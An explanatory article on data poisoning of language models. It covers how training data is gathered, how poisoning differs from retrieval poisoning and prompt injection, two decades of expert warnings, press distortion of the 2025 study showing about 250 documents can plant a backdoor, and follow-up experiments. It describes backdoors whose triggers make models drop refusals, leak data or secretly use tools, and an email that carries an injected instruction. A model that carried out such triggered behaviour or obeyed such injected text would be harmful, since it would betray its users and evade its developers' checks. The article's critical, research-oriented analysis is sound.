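# Expert warnings about data poisoning of AI services, and how seriously researchers take them

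## What data poisoning is and how it differs from other attacks

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds false material to the data or alters what is already there, and the developer unknowingly trains a model that misbehaves as the attacker intended. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Most current concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of text written by strangers.

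Data counts as poisoned only if someone added or changed it in order to change the model. Every large collection of text contains errors, prejudice and rubbish, so a model can repeat an old newspaper mistake without having been poisoned.

### How a language model becomes a service

Most commercial developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 models are the easiest place to see how training data is collected. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of over nine trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The pool includes web pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), scientific PDFs that the institute's own crawler fetched, program code from GitHub, mathematical writing and Wikipedia. Outsiders can add to much of this, since anyone can put up a web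 page or post code, and anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. But the institute's copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, so later edits never reached the model.

Filtering then removed more than half of the 238 million PDFs the crawler had gathered. Language checks, a spam test and failed text conversions cut them to 160 million, and the institute removed near-duplicates, documents with private information and low-quality text, which left 108 million. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which documents a model with 20.7 trillion tokens of training data, lists similar steps for its web text, plus a block on domains already known to be malicious. These steps may well remove careless poisoning, but a planted page in decent ordinary prose could get through, since none of them tests whether a page is true or why its author wrote it.

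The text that survives goes into pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, which used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, according to how far off the prediction was. The institute also repeated its best-rated web text up to seven times, so some documents appear more than once in training. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. Nearly 6 per cent of that mix is question-and-answer material that the institute generated from Reddit, so an anonymous poster's words can reach a model after software has rewritten them. A final stage, on 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on the model's size, extends the length of text the model can handle and completes the base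 model.

A base model continues text, and post-training teaches it to behave like an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on requests with good answers, then train it on pairs of answers where one is better, and then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass a check or please a rater. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe, reports 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About one example in seven came from WildChat, a collection of the public's conversations with a chatbot, and about 7,000 came from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project.

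To deploy a model, the developer puts it on servers and lets people use it through a chat page or a programming interface. Other companies build on it, sometimes after fine-tuning it further on their own records. Many services also add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a company's files for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. Vassilev and colleagues note that retrieval lets an operator change the information a system uses without retraining anything. This is important for distinguishing between types of attack.

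### Where someone could alter the data

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats pretraining, fine-tuning, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and answers) and preference training as separate targets. The people who could tamper with the data differ between these stages.

Outsiders have their best opportunity to poison data during collection, because developers gather material that outsiders have published. They have a smaller opportunity in post-training, if a developer reuses public conversations or volunteers' work. Contractors can poison data later, when they write example answers, rank pairs of answers or label data. Each contributor's share of a fine-tuning set is far larger than any web author's share of a pretraining pool. Insiders, meaning employees with access to the stored files, could in principle alter data at any stage, even after it has been filtered.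 In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) group people slightly differently when they ask companies about access, separating employees and clients from third parties or "anyone".

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes between developers who train from scratch on outside data, developers who download someone else's pretrained model and fine-tune it, and customers who outsource the training altogether. Customers who outsource training can do little more than test the model they get back. Each arrangement gives attackers an opportunity, but how often they exploit it is an empirical question.

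### What the attacker wants

Researchers usually sort poisoning by its effect on the finished model.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to lower a model's overall performance. In 2008 researchers showed that doctored training messages could make a spam filter block so much legitimate mail that it became useless. Developers tend to notice this damage because ordinary accuracy scores fall.

Poisoning that changes a model's answers on a chosen subject, which researchers call targeted poisoning, is harder to notice. For example, a shopping assistant might answer sensibly about everything except one brand of heater, which it describes as safe when it is not. General tests would not reveal the problem, and a developer would have to ask about that heater to find it.

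A backdoor has no visible effect until the model's input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or pattern that the attacker chose in advance. In the classic demonstration, from 2017, researchers trained an image classifier on pictures of stop signs with digital stickers added. It then misclassified signs that carried the sticker but classified others normally. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase that makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In the widely reported experiment of October 2025, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

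The last two aims, planting a backdoor and slanting a subject, are hard to separate in language models. If a model is poisoned to praise a politician whenever someone mentions the politician's name, either label fits. It is more useful to ask who has to supply the trigger. If it is a secret phrase, the attacker must poison the training data and later get the phrase into the finished model's input, but if it is a common name, ordinary users will supply it unknowingly.

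### How researchers measure it

Two numbers turn up in nearly every study. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define both formally. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned:

poisoning rate = poisoned training items ÷ all training items

An attack can look much smaller as a rate than as an absolute number. Two hundred and fifty poisoned examples would make up about 0.012 per cent of the fine-tuning set of 2.1 million above, but only about 0.0001 per cent of the 236 million documents in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, for the same work by the attacker. One of the main disputes in the field is whether the danger depends on the rate or the number.

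The attack success rate is the percentage of test cases in which the intended behaviour appears. The researcher takes N test inputs meant to bring the behaviour out, gives each result a score s between 0 (failure) and 1 (success), and averages:

attack success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

The researcher also decides what counts as success, so readers should interpret success rates carefully. A 95 per cent success rate at making a model print nonsense does not show how often the attack could make it write insecure code. If any wrong answer counts as success, a clean model that errs on 5 per cent of the test inputs already scores 5 per cent, so the study should report the rates for both the poisoned model and an unpoisoned one. Good studies also report how the poisoned model performs on normal inputs, since people would soon notice a backdoor that made it perform badly on those too.

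Neither number means much without a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. One attacker might be a stranger who can edit some public web pages, doesn't know which of them will survive filtering, and wants a chatbot to recommend a fraudulent shop. Another might be an engineer who can open the fine-tuning files and wants a secret phrase to unlock the model. An experiment that succeeds under the engineer's conditions is weak evidence of what the stranger could do. Many studies assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which is called the white-box setting. Cinà and colleagues concede that this assumption does not always match practice, but defend it as a way to study the worst case. That defence is fair as long as nobody cites the results as forecasts.

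### Has the model itself changed?

Several other attacks produce similar symptoms, and press reports often call them all "poisoning". Most can be sorted by whether they change the model's weights or only the input to a finished model.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Has the model changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds or alters training data | Yes |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with the weights or the training procedure | Yes |
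| Retrieval poisoning | Plants false content in sources the model looks up | No |
| Prompt injection | Places instructions in text the model reads | No |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | No |
| Model stealing | Copies the model's abilities or takes its files | No |

Retrieval poisoning is the attack most easily mistaken for data poisoning. Someone publishes a false page, and a chatbot finds it through search and repeats the falsehood, but the model's weights don't change.

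Prompt injection uses the same route to deliver an instruction instead of a false claim. For example, an email that an assistant is asked to summarise might contain an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so that text meant as data can work as a command. A single planted page can contain both a false claim and an instruction.

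In the stop-sign backdoor, the researchers changed the training pictures. An evasion attack leaves the training data alone, and the attacker instead carefully alters a stop sign so that the trained classifier mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

In model stealing, the attacker copies a model without corrupting anything, either by sending it many queries and using the answers to build an imitation or by taking its files. The theft can still make other attacks easier, because someone who has the weights can study them for weaknesses.

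Asking whether an attack changed a model's weights is not quite enough to identify data poisoning, because model poisoning changes them too. If a company downloads a tampered model from a public repository, the weights have been changed, but the attacker may never have touched the company's training data. Fendley and colleagues separate model poisoning from data poisoning for this reason, and complain that "poisoning" has no settled meaning even among researchers. Their review leaves out attacks on models that have already finished training. The NIST taxonomy, however, lists "knowledge base poisoning" as a technique of indirect prompt injection, which applies the word to an attack that doesn't change the model. A promotional article that a web-hosting company paid to place on TechCentral, a South African news site, uses the term even more loosely. It defines data poisoning as tampering with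 data used to "train or support" AI tools, and "support" would cover any web page a chatbot looks up.

The distinction matters because poisoned weights are much harder to fix than a false page in a company's files. An operator can delete or block the page, and the bad answers that depended on it stop. Poisoned weights remain in every copy of the model, including those in products that other firms have built on it. Retraining from scratch is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that making their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a modest model by commercial standards, took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, which would cost about $2.75 million at market rates. Developers can try cheaper repairs through further training, but these do not always remove a backdoor.

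A rough way to check a suspicious answer is to ask again with search and retrieval switched off. If the falsehood disappears, it likely came from something the system looked up. If it persists, the model probably learned it in training, though possibly from an honest error. The check does not work for a backdoor with a secret trigger phrase, because the model answers normally until someone supplies the phrase.

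Some attacks also become data poisoning over time. A false page that misleads a chatbot through search this month may be collected in next year's crawl and used to train the next model. Users' conversations can end up in a fine-tuning set. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors in industrial plants that operators often retrain on readings from normal operation, so false sensor readings later become training data. For systems like these, an incident report needs to include when the model was last trained and on what data.

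## The warnings and who gave them

The first people to warn about data poisoning were worried about spam filters and intrusion detectors, which in the 2000s were among the few learning systems that faced determined attackers. Spammers want to mislead filters, and because many filters learn from the mail they receive, spammers also write part of the training data.

### Filters and detectors, 2006 to 2012

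Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the problem in 2006 in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* They separated attacks on training data from attacks that only probe a finished system. Their worked example was a simple anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal activity looks like and flags everything else. They supported their warning with a classification of attacks and some mathematics on how much effort an attacker would need, so it concerned what could happen in principle.

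Other researchers attacked working designs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how Chung and Mok got a network-security program to learn attack signatures that matched harmless traffic. In 2008 Blaine Nelson, Barreno and others ran the experiment in which doctored messages made a spam filter useless. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) credits the same 2008 paper with identifying a subtler threat. A dishonest firm sends floods of spam that mention a competitor's name, so the filter treats the name as a sign of spam and moves the competitor's real offers to the junk folder. Customers find out only by asking the competitor why the emails stopped.

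By 2012 Nelson had moved to the University of Tübingen. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a method then widely used to sort items into two classes. They found that adding one carefully made image to a training set of 100 handwritten digits could raise the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Their practical argument, which has lasted better than the method they attacked, was that an outsider can rarely access a company's existing training data but can often supply new data. Security firms, for instance, collect malware samples from public repositories and decoy computers.

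The researchers acknowledged that their attacker knew the training data, which they called "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They defended it as a worst-case analysis and added that a real attacker could work from similar data instead. Results also varied considerably from run to run because the training sets were so small.

### Image classifiers and other people's models

By 2017 researchers feared that a company that trained an image classifier might have tampered with it. Deep neural networks took weeks to train on many processors, so people outsourced the training or downloaded finished models. As a sign of the demand, Gu and colleagues at New York University noted that the price of a 16-processor machine on Amazon's cloud hit its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before a major conference deadline.

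In their scenario, a customer orders a model, tests it on examples the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The new part of the warning was that a backdoored model passes this test. In the stop-sign demonstration, accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1 per cent, and the trigger still caused errors after the researchers retrained the model on Swedish signs.

Gu and colleagues conceded that their attacker was more powerful than those in earlier work, since a dishonest trainer can change the training procedure or set the weights by hand. Much of their warning is therefore about model poisoning, although they mainly used poisoned data in their experiments. They advised choosing a trustworthy supplier, which does little to help a developer whose data comes from strangers.

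In December 2020 Micah Goldblum and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and other American universities, published *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey that drew its evidence from other researchers' experiments. It argued that models now needed so much training data that developers had automated and outsourced its collection, leaving no trustworthy person to supervise it.

Cinà and colleagues, a mainly Italian group that included Biggio, published two more surveys in 2022. In the shorter one, they concluded that machine learning was not yet secure against poisoning, which they called one of the main threats to trustworthy AI. They pointed to an earlier survey in which companies feared it most, and to incidents such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned to repeat offensive remarks from its users.

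The same article sharply criticises the field. The group complained that some published attacks require control of the entire training set, which hardly any real attacker would have. The stealthiest attacks need so much computation that they may not work on large models. Few researchers had tested defences against an attacker who knew how those defences worked.

### From image sets to the open web

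In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues concluded that outsiders could tamper with training data taken from the web. They worked at Google, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and Robust Intelligence, a company that sold protection for AI systems. Any model trained on the public web, including a chatbot, could now be a victim. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 study for an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia.

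That study was about getting false material into a dataset. It was a separate question how much of that material would make a language model misbehave, and most researchers assumed it had to be a certain percentage of the training data. If so, large models had some protection because they were trained on more data. One earlier experiment had given the attacker 0.1 per cent of the training data, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

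### The warning of October 2025

Souly and colleagues challenged that assumption on 9 October 2025. The 13 authors came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic (which makes the Claude chatbot), the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Carlini, who by then worked at Anthropic, was a senior adviser on the project.

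They reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models and datasets grew. For their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger.

The team wrote in the paper that they had not checked whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they described earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They had tried only a few simple behaviours and did not know whether more complicated ones would take more documents. They also wrote that they had not demonstrated an attack from start to finish. They asked for more research on filtering data before training, finding backdoors afterwards, and whether further training with clean data removes them.

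The team's conclusion goes further than their experiments in saying that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". They reasoned that a larger dataset offers more places to plant material, while the attacker still needs about the same number of documents. Their experiments showed that this number stayed about the same for models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether larger datasets are easier to plant material in, and that may not be true if developers of larger models also filter more strictly.

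The partners described the result to the public in different terms. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* was the most careful, claiming success only against "every model we tested". Davies and Gal (2025), in a summary for their Oxford research group that shares the paper's title, wrote that 250 documents could be enough "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic announced the study under the headline *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, but added in the post that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

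The partners also differed on how worried people should be. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Turing Institute wrote that it would be "relatively easy" for an attacker to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. Anthropic thought the findings were of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty had always been getting chosen material into a training set. It pointed out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Anthropic's point seems stronger, because an attacker would also have to keep the 250 articles online and unnoticed until a developer collected them.

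### What the press made of it

Some of the exaggeration in the coverage began with Anthropic's headline. Futurism wrote that "even far bigger models" needed only a few hundred documents, and TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that this amount of corrupted data could disrupt models of any size. The evidence supports both statements only for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

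In her *Fortune* article *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI models*, Nolan (2025) wrongly claimed that the same small number of files had affected "the largest models on the market". The researchers had trained their own models for the main experiment and had tested no leading commercial system. The Independent named ChatGPT in its headline, *ChatGPT and other AI models can be ‘poisoned’ to spew gibberish*. The only OpenAI model the researchers attacked was the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned on examples they had prepared themselves, and nobody showed that a stranger's web pages had changed ChatGPT.

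Other reports stayed closer to the paper. InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* (2025) accurately repeated the researchers' claim that attacks become easier with scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* noted that attackers must still reach the data and get past any later defences. OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors* included the team's caution that a gibberish backdoor is unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models, the most capable ones. Nolan also included this caution, a paragraph after her mistake about size.

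The mistake about size may matter less than it seems. The attack's success hardly changed across a twentyfold range of model sizes, so it would not be very surprising if the pattern continued somewhat beyond that range. There is a larger gap between making a model produce gibberish and making it cause serious harm, and readers who saw only the headlines would not have known about it.

### Endorsements and doubts

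Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of artificial intelligence at Torrens University Australia, gave one of the strongest endorsements in an article that ScienceAlert republished later that month. He wrote that researchers had shown poisoning to be "both practical and scalable in real-world settings", citing the 250-document study and an experiment with medical misinformation. Both support the view that small amounts of poison can work in a laboratory. However, neither group poisoned a public service, and Souly and colleagues explicitly said that they had not demonstrated a complete attack, so "real-world" overstates what the two groups found.

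Sackley called the study a "quiet bombshell" in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a University of Southampton blog post. He wrote that the poisoned model had over 13 billion parameters, but the largest model in the study had 13 billion. He also wrote that poisoned data cannot be filtered out once it has entered the flow. The team's results are some evidence against this, because further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors, though slowly and unevenly.

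Mavroudis was less absolute when he spoke to Nolan. He mentioned preliminary evidence that training on curated data helps a model recover, and suggested that developers check their sources as manufacturers check suppliers. He worried about backdoors less obvious than gibberish. A certain sequence of words might make a model ignore its safety training, or a model might become slightly less helpful to people whose language or questions identified them as members of some group. Developers would soon notice a model that refused to answer, he said, but one that was merely "handicapped" would be harder to detect. The study tested a version of the first danger, in fine-tuning, but not the second.

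It is hard to find researchers who reject the result outright, and most of the doubts are about what it implies. Anthropic itself described poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. That is true, but the developer has to find a few hundred documents among billions without knowing the trigger, and Anthropic acknowledged that defences must work at that scale. A writer on the blog Birchtree had seen people share the study as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed. In *LLMs can be poisoned*, the writer replied that developers should guard against poisoning but that it was "not exactly a deal-breaker".

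### Search results and agents

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, gave a prominent warning in February 2026. His *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) recounts a journalist's prank. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. Schneier concluded that these systems "are not trustworthy, and yet they are going to be widely trusted".

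The conclusion may be right, but the example is almost certainly retrieval poisoning, because a day is far too short for a developer to train a model on a new page and release it. The chatbots also seemed to take the page more seriously for a while after the journalist added a line saying it was not satire, which would fit with them looking it up. Schneier's opening claim, that anyone can poison training data by creating a website, needs other evidence.

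The latest warnings concern agents, which are systems built on language models that can act for a user, for example by opening files, sending messages or running programs. Anthropic's post gives the example of a trigger phrase that makes a model leak sensitive data, and the AI Security Institute raised the same possibility. Poisoning an agent is more dangerous than poisoning a chatbot, since an agent can do damage before anyone reads its output. The October experiments did not test backdoors in agents, which Souly and colleagues listed as a subject for future work.

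### What the warners stand to gain

Anthropic builds the kind of model that the October warning concerns, and says it trains Claude on public text from across the internet. A company that publicises a weakness in its own type of product is speaking partly against its interest, which makes the warning more credible. But it also gains a reputation for taking safety seriously, and because the team ran its main tests on purpose-built models, customers learned nothing about how Claude itself would fare. Anthropic also offered the reassurance that poisoning favours defenders, which deserves the same caution. Google employed several of the 2023 study's authors and was in much the same position.

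Companies that sell protection have a simpler motive. One was Robust Intelligence, which employed one of Carlini's co-authors in 2023. Malwarebytes, which published *You can poison AI with just 250 dodgy documents* (2025), sells security software, and the TechCentral article that stretched the definition of poisoning was an advertisement for a web host. Neither Malwarebytes nor the web host carried out the October experiments, so their articles publicize the warning but add no evidence.

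The AI Security Institute sells nothing, but its mission depends on governments taking AI risks seriously, and its announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs on the team concerned. University researchers also benefit when a problem in their field looks urgent. Gu and colleagues hoped to motivate work on inspecting neural networks, and Cinà and colleagues ended with a list of research still to do. These incentives are ordinary and do not make the findings wrong.

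Replication by another team is a better safeguard. Souly and colleagues described their methods but held back code and data that might help attackers, and few outsiders could afford to train dozens of models from scratch. Repeating the fine-tuning tests would be much cheaper, because the team ran some of them on Llama 3.1, which anyone can download.

Specialists' agreement over twenty years is also less independent than the number of warnings suggests, because a few people helped write more than one of them. Nelson was an author in 2006, 2008 and 2012, Biggio in 2012 and 2022, and Carlini in 2023 and 2025.

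## Training experiments on how much poisoned data is needed

For years, few researchers tested the older belief that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data. Testing it requires varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately.

### Image classifiers under common conditions

Some of the early doubts about measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training set came from work on image classifiers. For *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark first released in 2020, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) kept the poisoning rate at 1 per cent while varying the size of the training set. The attacks' success rates followed no consistent trend, so two studies that both report a poisoning rate of 1 per cent may not be comparable.

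The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether published attacks still worked outside the conditions their inventors had chosen. Some inventors had run as few as ten trials, or had mostly tried one pairing of images, such as making a classifier mistake a plane for a frog. The group repeated the original tests of four well-known attacks 100 times each and got success rates of 69 to 92 per cent. Then they changed one condition at a time. When they randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as most developers do, one attack fell from 92 to 51 per cent and another from 88 to 19 per cent. A third fell from 69 to 18 per cent against a more widely used type of network. The attack that had scored 92 per cent targeted a single picture, and it worked only 7 per cent of the time when they mirror-reversed that picture. The changes to the training images were supposed to be invisible but were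 sometimes obvious, and one poisoned picture of a cat no longer looked like a cat.

The group then ran standard tests on six attacks, including two newer ones, with 1 per cent of the training images poisoned. The table shows success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10, a commonly used collection of small photographs.

| Attack | Original test, repeated | Fine-tuning, attacker has the model | Fine-tuning, attacker lacks the model | Training from scratch |
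|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| Bullseye polytope (newer) | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew (newer) | – | – | – | 26 |

The four older attacks performed poorly. The newer ones did better, and on a second image dataset Bullseye polytope succeeded 44 per cent of the time even when the network was trained from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many published methods posed no practical threat but that some recent ones should worry practitioners, which seems fair given the results.

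The benchmark is less informative about language models than about image models because it allowed only changes that a person would struggle to see. Someone who poisons web text may not need to hide the changes from people, because nobody reads most of the pages in a pretraining set.

### Seventy-two language models

Souly and colleagues tested the share assumption directly by training language models from scratch on data they had poisoned. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model saw 12 billion tokens and the largest saw 260 billion.

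The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, so that they could separate the effect of model size from that of data size. This made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each one they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They trained each setup three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

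The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers at that stage, because a base model will continue a harmful text even without the trigger. To test one, they would have had to post-train every model and then check whether the trigger undid its refusals.

They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a standard score for how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each one calculated from the tokens before it, then:

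perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A text scores 20 if the model gave every token in it a 1 in 20 chance. Ordinary prose scores low because each word makes the next easier to predict, while a string of random tokens scores very high. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the two scores. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50, since the text had noticeably deteriorated by that point.

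The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 on every model size and amount of data tested. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Large and small models learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, after about the same number of poisoned documents, although the largest had by then read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

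The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker's share of the largest dataset was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016 per cent

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the usual dataset.

In 2024 Yiming Zhang and others let their attacker control 0.1 per cent of the training data. For the largest model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. That is some 620 times their 250 documents. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Zhang's team assumed an attacker could control 0.1 per cent, and Souly and colleagues do not present that figure as a measured minimum.

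The figure of 250 is only the smallest number tested that worked, and the team tried nothing between 100 and 250. The real threshold could be 120, for example, and it could differ somewhat between model sizes without the team detecting it.

### Number against share

In the runs with half and double the data, the team changed the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping the model the same size, and the attack was about equally effective. This is evidence against the constant number, 250 documents, being a coincidence. It could have been one if two effects had happened to cancel out, because larger models learn more from each example but in this experiment also had more clean data to dilute the poison.

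The researchers also tested a trigger meant to make a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed training from a published copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger mostly failed to cause the switch, and the model's scores on standard tests hardly changed.

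The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before updating its weights. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. This may not matter much in practice, because a real attacker's documents would probably be scattered across batches.

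The number of poisoned examples that worked also depended heavily on the set-up. In a variant of the Pythia test, the team trained the model on entirely poisoned batches, starting from three different points in its training. The backdoor was strong after four batches in every case, however much clean text the model had already been trained on. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so this took about 4,100 poisoned sequences. The result supports the claim that clean data makes little difference, but it also shows that the number that works is not always 250.

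The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, with smaller numbers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. In one case, with 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, the model complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those that did not. Fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on some general tests, but a version fine-tuned without poison lost even more, so the drop would not have revealed the backdoor.

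The team fitted an equation to the Llama results, where n is the number of examples in the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

According to this equation, the attack would work half the time with about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, and with about 20 in a set of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data would therefore require only about three more poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate would fall from 1.7 to 0.02 per cent. The team warned that other equations would fit about as well, so the exact figures matter less than how slowly the requirement grows.

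They repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples than it had on Llama, and the team could not explain why because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. The success rate for the switch to German passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, made a bigger difference than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

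The closest thing to a replication since then is *SilentCall* (2026), which reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with a backdoor meant to make an agent secretly use one of its tools. A run counted as successful only if the attack worked at least 90 per cent of the time. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than their share of the data did. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The results therefore support focusing on the number of poisoned documents, but give little reason to expect that number to be small. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so dilution was tested over a much narrower range than in the Llama experiment, where it varied a hundredfold.

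The share of poisoned data still mattered in one way, because the clean examples kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour also appeared without the trigger, so a tester could catch the model without knowing what the trigger was.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen an attack. In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 similar lists that a copy without the German instruction had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael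 and never did so for anyone else. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4 per cent.

According to the researchers, a model needs clean examples for contrast. If every example contains both the number task and the name Michael, the data don't show which of them goes with the hidden trait, and training tends to link the trait to the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name links the trait to the name instead. In a fixed set of 30,000 examples, the effect peaked when 30 per cent of them were poisoned and vanished when all of them were. The researchers also found the effect in a small image classifier, whose error rate on marked digits rose from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent when they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits.

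Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, so their work refines the argument for counting those examples more than it overturns it. Their finding might partly explain why huge amounts of ordinary text do so little to protect a model in pretraining, though they tested only fine-tuning and a small classifier. Clean data unrelated to the poisoned task weakened the effect.

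### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that larger models can be more vulnerable to the same number of poisoned examples. They put 100 poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the errors the poison was meant to cause as the smallest one. They called the trend alarming because developers keep building larger models.

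Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested several families of models in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* and found that, on average, larger models learned harmful or slanted behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster than smaller ones. After five passes through the data, the relationship was statistically significant for two of their datasets, one of harmful questions and answers and one that steered the model's opinion of a subject. In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions appeared to be less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggested that this family might hold a clue to building more resistant models.

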